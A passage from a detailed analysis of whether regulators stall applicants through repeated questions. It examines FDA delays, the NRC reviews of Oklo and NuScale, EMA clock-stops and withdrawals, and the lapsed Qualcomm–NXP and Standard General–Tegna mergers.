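Some recent delays come from a staff shortage. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency, which lost many employees in 2025, still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, and that the shortage is affecting drug companies. Other complaints are about repeated rejections. Early in 2026 RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that Atara Biotherapeutics had received another complete response letter for one of its drugs. In July Hengrui Pharma and Elevar Therapeutics received their third for a cancer treatment. Whether a third letter is a stall depends on whether it repeats an old objection or raises a new one.

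The dispute over Tzield, a drug for type 1 diabetes, is more troubling. The FDA had put it in the fast-track national priority voucher programme, but the decision was delayed. BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg's role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026) describes a June 2026 memo by Michael Davis, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre. According to Davis, the previous acting head, Tracy Beth Høeg, had repeatedly overruled career scientists to block the approval and had failed to document the evidence for doing so.

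On that account, the case does badly on the four tests for telling a stall from an honest question. An objection to a drug's safety or effectiveness would bear on the decision, but without a record of the evidence nobody can check whether Høeg's did. The timing also looks poor, because the career scientists had already assessed the application and Høeg had not documented any new evidence that could have justified a late objection. The other two tests are whether a good answer would end the matter and whether the regulator says what would satisfy it. The case does badly on both because a company has little chance of answering an objection when the reasons for it are not on file.

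Davis was criticising a predecessor, and Høeg may have had scientific reasons that she never wrote down. But if the memo is right, a superior overruled reviewers who were ready to approve, in a programme meant to speed up decisions. This was the opposite of Merrell's pressure on Kelsey to approve. The FDA has since quietly shelved the programme, according to Liu.

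## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission: Oklo and NuScale

Nobody may run a commercial power reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and applicants never get one automatically because the agency has failed to decide. The NRC therefore doesn't need to ask questions to gain time, as the FDA did with thalidomide. Critics in the industry still accuse it of asking so many that applicants run out of money or give in. The cases of two small-reactor developers, Oklo and NuScale, help to test that claim. The NRC rejected Oklo's application in 2022 because the company had failed to give adequate answers. NuScale answered the agency's questions and won approval, after spending more than half a billion dollars on preparing its application and getting it through the review.

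### Requests for additional information

The NRC calls its information requests "requests for additional information", or RAIs. According to the NRC's staff instruction *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021), a technical reviewer should draft the safety evaluation before asking anything, then request whatever is needed to support the conclusions that the application does not. Each RAI should cite the regulation at stake, describe the problem and state what the applicant must supply. A branch chief approves the RAI, and a project manager sends the applicant a draft of it and offers a call to clarify it.

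Reviewers look for "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public, and the NRC tells them not to pursue zero risk. They may still ask questions when nothing is missing from the application, for instance to repeat one of the applicant's calculations. Each technical branch should try to ask only one round of questions, and a second round needs the agreement of senior managers. This makes it harder for one reviewer to delay an application by raising new subjects.

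The applicant normally has 30 days to answer, up to 60 if the branch chiefs agree, and longer if their superiors do. The review clock does not stop automatically, but a late answer can delay the part of the evaluation that depends on it. If the applicant does not answer in time, federal regulations allow the NRC to deny the application, much as the FDA treats an unanswered device submission as withdrawn.

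The applicant also pays for the time that NRC staff spend on the review, so each question means paying its own engineers to answer and the NRC to read the answer. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, put NuScale's fees at over $28 million for the first 14 months, or about $2 million a month, in *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018). NuScale expected to pay $55–65 million by the end. It counted more than a quarter of a million review hours in its *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review* (2021), which, combined with the expected total, suggests very roughly $220 to $260 an hour.

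### Oklo's Aurora

Oklo, a Californian start-up with fewer than 35 employees, wanted to build a reactor called Aurora at Idaho National Laboratory. It would generate only 1.5 megawatts of electricity. Oklo had been talking to the NRC since 2016, and on 11 March 2020 it applied for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation.

The NRC found large gaps in the application. Normally it would have declined to accept the application, given Oklo up to six months to fill the gaps, and offered the company the chance to withdraw if it could not. Instead, staff accepted the application on 5 June 2020 under a new two-step process, according to the NRC's letter to Oklo, *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022). Oklo would spend about five months supplying information on four subjects, and staff would then set a schedule for the full review. Staff still hoped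 to finish within the NRC's standard 36 months.

Two of the subjects proved intractable. One was the maximum credible accident, the worst that could plausibly happen, which shapes much of the rest of the safety analysis. The other was safety classification, which identifies the parts of the plant that must meet the strictest standards because public safety depends on them. Oklo claimed that Aurora needed no such parts to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. The NRC wanted to know how Oklo had reached that conclusion.

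NRC staff asked about this at public meetings in August 2020 and sent requests for additional information in September. Oklo replied on 30 October. In November the NRC closed one of the four subjects, the question of which regulations applied to Aurora, and merged quality assurance into safety classification. It told Oklo what it still needed on the remaining two. On 2 December Oklo asked the NRC to pause the review and stop drafting questions.

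Oklo responded in July 2021 with two reports on its general methods, one of them on accidents. In August NRC staff listed five shortcomings in the accident report and three in the other. They met Oklo three times in September to explain. Oklo sent revised versions in October, but staff found no substantive new information in them. On 6 January 2022 the NRC denied the application "without prejudice", meaning that Oklo could apply again.

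Oklo's founders said in Morning Consult's *Following NRC Denial, Oklo Says It Plans to Promptly Resubmit* (2022) that the NRC's denial had surprised them. Jacob DeWitte, the chief executive, said the NRC had sounded enthusiastic at a November meeting. His co-founder Caroline Cochran said they had applied days before the pandemic lockdowns, which prevented the long sessions between engineers that Oklo had planned. In Reuters Events' *Oklo's rejected license application a bump in the road, say founders*, DeWitte complained that talks about a small, simple reactor had got "caught up in the procedural aspects".

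The pandemic does not explain the outcome very well, although it may have caused some misunderstandings. The NRC described the gaps in writing in June 2020, November 2020 and August 2021, and Oklo had more than a year to respond after the first RAIs.

### Was it a refusal on the merits?

The NRC formally refused Oklo's application and wrote that it had made no finding on the safety of the Aurora reactor. Staff still had to make a technical judgement when they decided that Oklo had supplied concepts rather than methods that someone else could repeat. They were judging Oklo's proof, so the application would have failed even if the reactor was as safe as Oklo believed.

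The NRC appears to have asked its questions in good faith. They concerned the core of the safety analysis, and the NRC raised them within three months of receiving the application. It closed the one subject that Oklo had settled and explained in detail what it needed on the others. Oklo could also have used an industry method for selecting accidents and classifying equipment, which the NRC endorsed in June 2020. Oklo had taken part in a trial of that method but based its application on its own approach.

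If the NRC had wanted to wear Oklo down, it could have kept the application open and kept asking questions. Denying the application gave Oklo a decision to challenge. *Oklo Aurora Combined License Application* (Federal Register, 2022) gave the company until 10 February 2022 to demand a hearing, and Oklo would have had to identify the statements in its documents that answered the RAIs. The NRC probably erred in accepting the application. Under its usual procedure, Oklo would have learned in 2020 that it had to fill the gaps before a review could begin. Instead, Oklo celebrated the acceptance as a milestone, and the NRC publicly rejected the application 19 months later.

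### The Department of Energy as a way out

DeWitte expected the denial to delay Oklo by a few months and still hoped to start Aurora by 2025. In September 2022 the company sent the NRC a plan for a new round of licensing. It then made the reactor much bigger. Nuclear News' *Oklo secures DOE PDSA approval* (2026) gives the current maximum as 75 megawatts, 50 times the output in the denied application.

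The NRC licenses commercial reactors, but the Department of Energy (DOE) can authorise reactors for research, development and demonstration. After executive orders from President Trump in May 2025, DOE streamlined its process and that August selected 11 projects, including Oklo's, for a pilot programme. Oklo moved to DOE more than three years after the NRC's denial, and had gone back to the NRC first, though NEI Magazine describes the move as a response to the denial.

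Oklo broke ground for Aurora in September 2025. In March 2026 it asked DOE to review its preliminary safety analysis, and it announced DOE's approval on 11 June. The analysis covers possible accidents and safety controls, largely the same subjects on which Oklo had failed to satisfy the NRC. DOE took three months, whereas Oklo had spent 22 months at the NRC without even getting a review schedule. The difference may not mean that DOE is more lenient, because the design has changed, Oklo has had four more years to work on it, and DOE must still approve a final safety analysis before Aurora can run. The American Nuclear Society's *NSDA approved for Oklo's Aurora Fuel Fabrication Facility* gives Oklo's target for that as late 2027 or early 2028.

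Unlike the NRC, DOE also has a stake in getting Aurora built. It has granted Oklo access to five tonnes of government-owned fuel for the first Aurora and given the company research grants.

A smaller Oklo reactor has already completed the DOE process. World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) reports that the Groves test reactor in Texas achieved its first chain reaction in August 2026, less than a year after groundbreaking, and that DOE cleared it for unrestricted operation in November.

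A reactor authorised this way still needs an NRC licence to produce commercial power. Oklo's *Regulatory*, a page on the company's website, says that Oklo will convert Aurora's DOE authorisation into one. A rule that the NRC finalised in October 2026 lets applicants rely on test data from DOE projects, although the agency will still make its own safety judgement. Oklo may find the NRC's old questions easier to answer, because measurements from a working reactor are better evidence than a theoretical accident analysis. The NRC will probably also find it harder to refuse a plant that has already been built.

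### NuScale's review

NuScale Power applied on 31 December 2016 for certification of a small reactor cooled by ordinary water. Certification approves a standard design that power companies can use in their licence applications. NRC staff completed their safety evaluation in August 2020, 41 months after accepting the application and within their 42-month schedule. But before applying, NuScale had already spent eight years in preliminary talks with the NRC, for which it paid $12 million in fees.

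By mid-November 2017, less than a year after NuScale applied, NRC staff had asked it 1,111 questions. When a member of the public requested the final total in November 2025, the agency gave no figure and referred her to a list on its website, according to NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*. NuScale says it made about two million pages available to reviewers. It also attended some 40 meetings of the NRC's independent advisory committee.

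The half a billion dollars covers both developing the application and the review. In 2018, NuScale expected fees of $67–77 million, including those for the preliminary talks. If that estimate was right, fees made up about a seventh of the total. Most of the rest presumably paid for design, testing and paperwork, some of which NuScale would have needed anyway to build a working reactor.

NuScale was responsible for some of the waiting. According to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), staff proposed 30 days for answering requests for additional information, and NuScale asked for 60. The company met the longer deadline about 70% of the time on the main application, and many of its late answers concerned the hardest issues.

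### Which questions changed the reactor

NuScale changed its design substantially during the review, sometimes in response to questions from NRC staff and sometimes on its own initiative. For example, it had applied before finishing tests on a new set of valves for the emergency cooling system, and staff needed the results. After running the tests, the company had to make numerous changes to the valve system.

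Another problem involved boron, which operators dissolve in a reactor's cooling water to absorb neutrons and restrain the chain reaction. After the emergency system opened, steam could condense into water with little boron in it. If that water flowed into the core, the chain reaction might start again. The NRC lists this problem, unstable flow in the steam generators, and the behaviour of the containment in some accidents among the notable issues that led to changes. It does not say which of these its own staff discovered.

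NuScale thinks other demands did not improve safety. It had to analyse events far less likely than one in a million per reactor per year, including some that would not have damaged the core. NuScale, like earlier applicants, had also planned to leave details of the radiation shielding around pipes until the final design, but staff wanted them sooner.

The NRC and NuScale disagree most clearly about the equipment that would check for combustible gas after a severe accident. NRC staff worried that radioactive material could leak through it. The NRC lists this leak risk among the problems that led to design changes, while NuScale argues that the staff's demand was unnecessary and departed from the agency's own guidance.

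The two sides had not settled that argument by the deadline. The NRC approved the design except for three matters, which it left for a later licence application. World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* identifies them as the gas monitoring leak, the shield wall and the strength of the steam generator tubes. NuScale disliked the exclusion for gas monitoring but called it the only viable way to finish on time. When a regulator has doubts about one part of a product, excluding that part is a useful alternative to another round of questions about the whole.

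### Does the NRC wear applicants down?

NuScale's concessions are the best evidence that prolonged questioning can pressure an applicant to give way. The company wrote that an applicant too often "effectively has little choice but to concede Staff's position" if it wants the review to keep moving. Fees alone were about $2 million a month, so making a pointless change could be cheaper than arguing against it. NuScale took one dispute about a valve to the agency's commissioners in December 2018, and they told staff to rely less on strict criteria where safety did not require them. NuScale later asked for a regular appeal process. The NRC refused, saying applicants could already approach senior managers or the commissioners.

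The pressure made NuScale concede details but not give up. The Nuclear Energy Institute's figures for other designs look more damaging.

| Design | Questions by November 2017 | Years under review | Status in November 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | 2,317 | 9.6 | Certified |
| System 80+ | 532 | 8.1 | Certified |
| AP600 | 5,005 | 7.5 | Certified |
| AP1000 | 7,022 | 8.4 | Certified |
| ESBWR | 7,345 | 9.1 | Certified |
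| US EPR | 8,055 | 7.2 | Suspended in 2015 |
| US-APWR | 9,044 | 9.9 | Slowed at the applicant's request |
| APR1400 | 2,378 | 2.9 | Under review |
| NuScale | 1,111 | 0.9 | Under review |

The two designs with the most questions also stalled, but the totals partly reflect how long each review lasted. The US EPR drew about 1,100 questions a year, roughly as many as NuScale faced in its first eleven months. Reviewers ask most of their questions early, so NuScale's rate probably fell later. When a company slows its own review, reviewers also have more years to ask questions.

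The institute argues that staff asked for more detail than they needed and reopened matters the NRC had already approved. It represents the companies that pay the fees, but its complaint about excessive detail fits NuScale's account. Applicants interviewed for *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, were generally satisfied with the RAI process, although they had concerns, including that staff sometimes departed from guidance. However, the NRC handles more than 2,500 applications a year, and few are as demanding as a new reactor design.

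Between 2007 and 2009, power companies filed 18 applications to build and run 28 reactors. The NRC approved eight of them, covering 14 reactors, and the companies suspended or withdrew the other ten applications. The industry has finished only two of the 14 approved reactors, which suggests that the NRC's questions were not the main obstacle. The licence review for those two, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, took about four years, and their construction ran far behind schedule.

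The other 12 had permission and still did not get built, so something else must have stopped them. Shale gas had made gas-fired electricity cheap, demand was growing slowly, and few companies could finance a reactor costing many billions of dollars. The same conditions would have discouraged the companies that gave up before getting a licence. Regulation may still have contributed, because a company that waited four years for its licence had to decide whether to invest in a much worse market than the one in which it applied. NRC requirements can also make a reactor more expensive to build. But the record does not show that most of these companies gave up because of the questions.

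### The deadlines ordered in 2025

A 2019 law required the NRC to publish milestone schedules, but these were only targets. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the agency to replace them with fixed deadlines, including a maximum of 18 months for a final decision on building and operating a new reactor. The deadlines become binding once the NRC finalises the necessary rules, according to *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*, by the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group. The NRC has given the order high priority. During a lapse in federal funding, it stopped normal operations but said it would continue essential work under the order, according to a notice on its web page *Requests for Additional Information Regarding the NuScale US600 Design*.

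Reviews had begun to speed up before the order. For NuScale's second, more powerful design, the NRC set an internal target of November 2024, six months before the order, for a draft safety evaluation with no open questions. The agency approved the design in May 2025, less than two years after accepting the application, while the first design had taken 41 months. Staff already knew the basic reactor, so this is a poor guide to how quickly they could review something as unfamiliar as Aurora.

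A fixed deadline also doesn't change the default outcome, because an applicant still has no licence if the NRC misses it. Staff who are short of time can ask more of their questions in preliminary talks, before the clock starts. NuScale's eight years of such talks would not have counted towards an 18-month limit. Staff can also refuse to accept incomplete applications, or deny them as they denied Oklo's. A shorter deadline may therefore mean that a company with weak answers is refused sooner.

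## The European Medicines Agency: clocks stopped for the applicant

The NRC's review schedule kept running while NuScale prepared its answers, whereas EMA stops its clock while applicants prepare theirs. Stopping the clock would suit a regulator that wanted to stall, but EMA has been trying to shorten the pauses, and many companies have been asking for longer ones.

### The 210 days

A company can apply to sell a new medicine throughout the EU by sending a single application to EMA under the centralised procedure. The agency's human medicines committee assesses the application and gives an opinion, and the European Commission then decides whether to authorise the medicine. The assessment's 210 active days include only the time experts spend evaluating the company's evidence, according to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026). EMA's *Time allowed for applicants to respond to questions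 and issues* (2009), a guideline the agency still applies, limits how long the clock can stop while the company answers questions.

| Active day | What happens | Time the company has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assessment begins | |
| 120 | The committee sends a list of questions, and the clock stops | 3 months, or up to 6 with a good scientific reason |
| 121 | The clock restarts once the company has answered | |
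| 180 | The committee sends a list of outstanding issues, and the clock stops again | 1 month, or 2 in exceptional cases |
| 210 | Last day for the committee's opinion | |

After any re-examination, the Commission makes its decision within 67 days of receiving the opinion. In 2025 the average time from the start of the assessment to the Commission's decision was 421 days, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*.

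This timetable makes it hard for EMA to exhaust a company by repeatedly raising new subjects. The guideline normally allows a third pause only for an inspection or for advice from additional experts. *Frequency and Variation of Clock-Stop During EMA Assessment for Oncology Products* found that every cancer medicine it studied went through both pauses, but additional pauses were rare. After the first list of questions, the company can also meet the lead assessors to clarify what they are asking and check whether its planned answers are suitable. A demand for a large new trial could still end an application, because few such trials can be completed in six months.

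The heart drug's review took 332 days because the company answered the first list of questions in three months and the second in one. With the longest extensions, the company would answer the first list on 1 December 2027 and the second on 30 March 2028. The committee would give its opinion on 29 April 2028, four months later than without them, but would still have used only 210 days of review time.

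Some reviews have taken much longer. *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* lists active and stopped days for individual veterinary medicines, which a separate committee assesses.

| Veterinary medicine | Application validated | Opinion | Active days | Stopped days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluevac 3, a bluetongue vaccine for sheep and cattle | 18 October 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 89 | 0 | 89 |
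| Elmaro, for nausea in dogs and cats | 20 December 2023 | 12 February 2025 | 209 | 211 | 420 |
| Omeprazole TriviumVet, for stomach ulcers in dogs | 10 May 2023 | 12 February 2025 | 208 | 436 | 644 |
| Vectormune HVT-AIV, a bird flu vaccine for chickens | 15 March 2023 | 12 February 2025 | 209 | 491 | 700 |

The committee spent almost exactly the same time on each of the last three products, but their makers waited between 14 and 23 months for an opinion. The clock was stopped for 70% of the chicken vaccine's review. These dates do not show whether the questions were unusually hard or the company was slow to answer them.

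### Longer pauses at the company's request

EMA complains about clock-stops, which it would have little reason to do if it were using them to avoid decisions. In 2022 the average application for a human medicine spent 205 days with the clock stopped and 196 days under assessment, according to EMA's *Improving efficiency of approval process for new medicines in the EU*. In 2023 the figures were 198 and 204 days. That year 42% of applicants asked for extra time because their data had not been mature enough when they applied.

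Under the guideline, companies have about 120 days in total to answer both lists, unless they get an extension. The average pause in 2022 was nearly three months longer than that. The guideline had long discouraged the kind of "premature" applications that Citeline described. Under it, companies should not include substantial data from new studies in their answers unless the committee has asked for them, but EMA had not been enforcing the guideline strictly.

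These pauses keep a medicine off the market, just as stalling by the regulator would, but here the company has asked to wait. It may well prefer a late approval to an early refusal. Patients may not lose much either, because the company might otherwise apply months later, when the data are ready. The extra work falls mainly on EMA's assessors, who have to examine an unfinished application and return to it when the rest of the evidence arrives.

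Companies are not responsible for all of the waiting. In its *Mid-year report 2025* (2025), EMA said it wanted a change of culture so that assessors would concentrate on key questions and not "nice-to-haves". A question that is merely nice to have has little bearing on the decision. EMA evidently thought such questions common enough to justify new workbooks and workshops for assessors.

Pink Sheet's *Watching The Clock Stop* describes a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that identified clock-stops as the main reason the EMA's reviews take longer than the FDA's. The FDA's clock for new drugs keeps running while the company answers questions.

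### What happened when EMA refused extra time

In April 2024 EMA introduced a standard form that companies must use to justify requests for a longer pause. In July it stopped granting extensions to companies that wanted to repair an immature application or deal with a problem they could have foreseen. Its committees now discuss every request.

Pink Sheet's *EMA's Tougher Stance On Substandard Filings Shows Early Success* reports that no company withdrew its application because EMA had refused an extension, and that the companies answered in the agreed time. Some of them had evidently asked for more time than they needed. Their answers might have been better with another three months, but a company that has already paid for an application has good reason to submit the best answer it can.

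The average pause also became shorter. Taylor (2025), in *EMA opens door to reliance on FDA GMP inspections*, gives averages of 182 days for 2024 and 150 for the first half of 2025. Taylor describes these as the length of the extensions, but they probably cover the whole clock-stop, because the guideline allows at most about four months of extensions in total. EMA's *Key achievements in 2025* gives an average of 159 days for the whole year. The average would have been 147 without two medicines whose makers had obtained long pauses before the committee began examining requests systematically.

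EMA had more control over the length of these delays than its complaints suggested. The companies asked for the extra time, but the committee had to agree to it, and the average delay fell once the committee began refusing requests. Asking fewer unnecessary questions may also have helped, although EMA was still preparing most of its training on how to avoid them in mid-2025.

### Withdrawal before a negative opinion

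A company that expects a negative opinion can withdraw its application at any time before the committee votes. EMA's *Monthly statistics report* (2026) shows how often companies have done this.

| Outcome | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive first opinion | 76 | 113 | 102 | 40 |
| Negative first opinion | 4 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Withdrawn before a first opinion | 15 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
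| Withdrawn after a first opinion | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Re-examination requested | 4 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Positive opinion after re-examination | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Between 2023 and 2025, companies withdrew 38 applications before the committee's first opinion, while 19 applications received a negative one. Counting only formal refusals would therefore miss two-thirds of the applications that failed at this stage. In the first half of 2026, negative opinions outnumbered early withdrawals, but the numbers are too small to indicate a trend.

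Total withdrawals rose from 10 in 2024 to 20 in 2025, the first full year of the stricter policy on extensions. There were 18 in 2023, before the policy began, so the rise may not be a delayed effect of it.

(EMA's totals for 2025 vary. EMA's *Human medicines in 2025* (2026) gives 104 positive opinions, seven negative ones and 22 withdrawals. The difference in opinions probably reflects the two that changed after re-examination.)

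A company that stays in the procedure after the committee has turned against its medicine has only a modest chance of success. Companies requested 18 re-examinations between 2023 and 2025, and four ended in a positive opinion. In January 2026 the committee gave a positive opinion on Rezurock, a treatment for a complication of transplants, after a negative one in 2025. A company that withdraws before the first opinion gives up the chance of such a reversal but avoids a formal refusal by the Commission.

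### What the public can see

The committee's doubts become public even if the company withdraws its application. According to EMA's guide to its publications, the agency first publishes a plain-language account of the assessment up to the withdrawal, along with the company's withdrawal letter and the reason it gives, normally on the Friday after the committee's next meeting. Within three months, EMA adds the last assessment report that the committee adopted, with commercial secrets removed. It publishes the company's clinical study reports about five months after the letter.

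A European withdrawal is therefore much easier to study than most American complete response letters. The main gap is early withdrawals, because EMA has no assessment report to publish if the committee has not yet adopted one.

An outsider can use these documents to judge whether a withdrawal was in effect a refusal. For example, the company behind the heart drug might say it withdrew because its commercial strategy had changed. If the committee had found in its last report that the trials did not show a benefit, the company was probably avoiding a negative opinion. If only the wording of the label was still unsettled, the commercial explanation would be easier to believe.

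EMA gives only a rough total. In its review of 2025 it attributes most of the 20 withdrawals to data that were insufficient to support an authorisation. "Most" means at least 11. Even if these included all six companies that withdrew after a first opinion, at least five of the 14 that withdrew earlier did so because their evidence was too weak. The true number is probably higher. (EMA's review describes all 20 withdrawals as coming before an opinion, which conflicts with the monthly statistics.)

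Insufficient data do not prove that a medicine is dangerous or useless. As in Oklo's case, the regulator is judging the applicant's proof, and a better trial might change the result. But a company that withdraws after the committee has adopted a report on the evidence is responding to a provisional judgement, whereas endless questioning can amount to a de facto refusal by keeping an applicant from getting any judgement.

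Small and medium-sized companies withdraw more often than others. Between 2023 and 2025 they had eight withdrawals and 23 positive opinions, according to EMA's activity report. That is about one withdrawal for every three positive opinions, compared with about one for every six among all applicants. One reason may be that a small company cannot pay for another study while its only product waits for approval. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the total for all applicants includes many biosimilars. These are near-copies of existing biological medicines and seldom fail; the committee has approved 165 of the 181 it has assessed since 2005.

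### The new pharmaceutical law

The EU is replacing the legislation behind this procedure. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, provisionally agreed on new rules in December 2025. In June 2026, EMA expected these rules to apply from late 2028, so a company applying in late 2026 still faces the 210-day limit and the 2009 guideline.

The Commission's original 2023 proposal would reduce the limit from 210 active days to 180. That would bring the opinion on the heart drug forward by 30 days, but the company would still spend 122 days preparing its answers. To shorten the rest of the wait, EMA needs more complete applications and fewer unnecessary questions. Pink Sheet reported that the reform proposals could also reduce clock-stop time.

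EMA also wants companies to submit applications when they said they would, so that assessors are free to review them. Its *H2-25 MAAs pipeline monitoring exercise* (2026) found that companies submitted only 57% of the applications expected in the second half of 2025 on time, up from 48% in the same part of 2023. Many gave less than two months' warning of a delay. EMA says that current law limits its power to take stricter measures, and it plans to look for new measures as it prepares for the new legislation.

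## Mergers that expired under review: Qualcomm and NXP, Standard General and Tegna

Many drug companies ask EMA for longer pauses. Companies that have agreed to merge are usually in more of a hurry, because their agreement has an end date after which either side may withdraw. A regulator can stop the deal by continuing its review past that date. The American chip maker Qualcomm lost a $44 billion acquisition this way in China in 2018, and the hedge fund Standard General lost an $8.6 billion one in the United States in 2023.

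### Why a merger has an end date

Buyer and seller agree on a price when they sign, but they may wait a year or two for permission to complete the sale. Meanwhile the seller cannot easily accept a better offer, and the business may become worth more or less than the agreed price. Banks that have promised to lend the buyer money face a similar risk, so they commit only for a limited time. The deal therefore has an end date, after which everyone can walk away. The buyer often agrees to pay a termination fee if the sale has not been approved by then.

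The standstill forbids the companies to complete the deal first and answer questions later. A large merger may need approval in many countries, and one authority can, by not deciding, hold up a deal that all the others have approved. In American antitrust review, companies can start the final 30-day wait themselves by answering the regulator's questions. Qualcomm had no such option in China, and neither did Standard General at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters.

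### Qualcomm and NXP

Qualcomm agreed in October 2016 to buy NXP, a Dutch maker of chips for cars and connected devices. According to Semiconductor Today (2018), the deal needed nine approvals and had all but China's by January 2018. The FTC had cleared it without a Second Request, and the European Commission had approved it with conditions.

A Chinese merger review can last at most 180 days, but companies can give the regulator more time by withdrawing their application and filing it again, as the law firm McDermott explains in *Merger Control in China Following the Termination of Qualcomm/NXP*. In April 2018 China's Ministry of Commerce asked Qualcomm and NXP to withdraw and refile, and they agreed. They also moved the deadline for completing the deal from 25 April to 25 July, according to Qualcomm (2018). If any approval was still missing at 11:59 p.m. New York time on 25 July, Qualcomm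 would have to pay NXP $2 billion by 9 a.m. the next day.

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which had replaced the ministry as merger regulator, extended its own deadline from 15 August to 14 October, according to the news site PYMNTS. The later date is 180 days after 17 April, so SAMR was probably counting from the new filing. The companies' extended agreement covered only the first 99 of those days, so SAMR could let it lapse without missing its own deadline.

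Yicai Global's *China's Silence Sounds Death Knell for Qualcomm's NXP Deal* reported that SAMR was silent as the end date passed. Qualcomm ended the agreement on 26 July, paid the $2 billion termination fee, and announced that it would spend up to $30 billion buying back its own shares. It had no prohibition to challenge because China had never issued one.

A day later, SAMR called the companies' decision regrettable, said that Qualcomm's latest proposals did not resolve its competition concerns, and said it hoped to keep talking "within the review period", according to AFP's *China dodges blame for Qualcomm-NXP merger demise* (2018). Chinese regulators feared that the merged company would have a virtual monopoly. Officials in Beijing denied any connection with the trade dispute, in which the United States had just imposed 25% tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods. NXP (2018) attributed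 the termination to the lack of approval and did not accuse China of retaliating.

There are good reasons to doubt the denial. McDermott thought Qualcomm could have met the competition concerns by accepting conditions, and cited public reports that it was close to doing so before the Trump administration threatened further tariffs in early July. The firm also believed China had never before failed to approve a global merger that other regulators had cleared. On the day Qualcomm gave up, Chinese regulators approved another large merger, between the French eyewear company Essilor and its Italian counterpart Luxottica, which is consistent with retaliation against the United States.

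The best evidence that politics mattered came in December 2018, when the two governments agreed a truce in their trade dispute. Fortune (2018) reported that, according to the White House, President Xi Jinping was now "open to approving" the merger if the companies presented it again. Qualcomm replied that the deadline had passed and the deal was over. If Xi could offer to approve the merger as part of a trade truce, competition was probably not the only obstacle. But the account of his offer came from the American side, and he may have expected further concessions from Qualcomm.

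### Standard General's fifteen months

Standard General, run by the investor Soo Kim, agreed on 22 February 2022 to buy Tegna, which owned 64 television stations. The price was $24 a share, or $5.4 billion, plus Tegna's debts. It would rise if the deal took longer than nine months to close. According to S&P Global (2022), the increase would be 5 cents a share per month at first and 12.5 cents in the fifteenth month. With about 225 million shares, that is roughly $11 million a month, rising to $28 million.

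The fifteen months ended on 22 May 2023, the agreement's final end date. More than a dozen lenders had promised money until then, and Standard General said it could not extend the deadline, according to NextTV's *Standard General Makes Formal Appeal to FCC on Tegna Deal*.

Nobody may transfer an American broadcasting licence without the FCC's consent, and the FCC may consent only if it finds that the transfer serves the public interest. Its informal goal is to decide within 180 days. For Standard General, the 180 days ran from 21 April to 18 October 2022.

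The FCC's *Hearing Designation Order* (2023) describes two information requests that FCC staff sent the companies. On 3 June, staff asked how the merger would affect local programming, staffing and the fees that Tegna's stations charged cable companies. The companies answered in ten days. On 29 September, with less than three weeks of the 180 days left, staff asked for more documents, including investor presentations and anything about job cuts. The companies answered in two weeks.

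The companies therefore spent only 24 days answering questions, out of the 309 between the start of the review and the FCC's decision to hold a hearing. The FCC had other matters to deal with in the remaining time. Unions and other opponents filed objections, and other government departments had to examine the foreign investors behind the bid, which they finished eight months after the initial filing. In December Standard General offered commitments on fees and jobs, and the FCC asked the public to comment on them.

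On 24 February 2023, the head of the FCC's Media Bureau sent the Standard General and Tegna merger applications to an administrative law judge for a hearing, without a vote of the commissioners. The merger agreement was due to expire 87 days later.

### The regulator's reasons

The judge was to examine whether the merger would lead to job losses at local stations and harm their service, and whether its unusual structure would raise cable and satellite bills.

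Cable and satellite companies pay stations for the right to carry their programmes, and ultimately pass the cost on to customers. Some carriage contracts let a broadcaster that buys more stations charge its existing rates for them too. Under the Tegna deal, Cox Media Group, a broadcaster controlled by the investment firm Apollo, would first transfer to Standard General a company that owned a single Boston station. That company would then acquire Tegna. Because the Boston station's owner would formally be the buyer, the station's higher rates could immediately apply to Tegna's stations, of which there were about sixty. The parties to the deal replied that most cable customers belonged to providers that had negotiated, or would negotiate, contracts with Tegna after news of the sale had leaked. Standard General also pledged not to use the merger to raise the fees.

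The questions were relevant if cable fees and local jobs are part of the public interest, which the companies and several members of Congress disputed. Their timing is harder to justify, because the first information request covered both subjects, so the FCC knew about them more than eight months before it ordered the hearing.

Jessica Rosenworcel, then the head of the FCC, defended the order in a letter to Congress (FCC, 2023). She wrote that the law did not let the commission "reject" a transfer and required it to hold a hearing if it could not find that the transfer served the public interest. She also argued that the review was not exceptionally long, since at least seven major reviews in two decades had lasted more than 375 days. The longest took 908 days, of which the FCC counted only 177 on its informal clock.

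Her legal point also supports the critics, because it means the FCC could not have refused the merger quickly even if it had wanted to. A hearing could take a year. Even if the FCC had ordered one when its 180 days ran out in October, the companies would have had only seven months left, so almost any referral to a hearing would have ended the deal.

### No decision in time for a court

Kim replied that "a decision delayed is a decision denied", according to Bloomberg Law's *Tegna Buyer Asks FCC to Change Course, Vote on $5.4 Billion Deal* (2023). Investors seem to have agreed, since Tegna's shares fell by as much as 24% on the first trading day after the order, to $16.58, far below the $24 offered.

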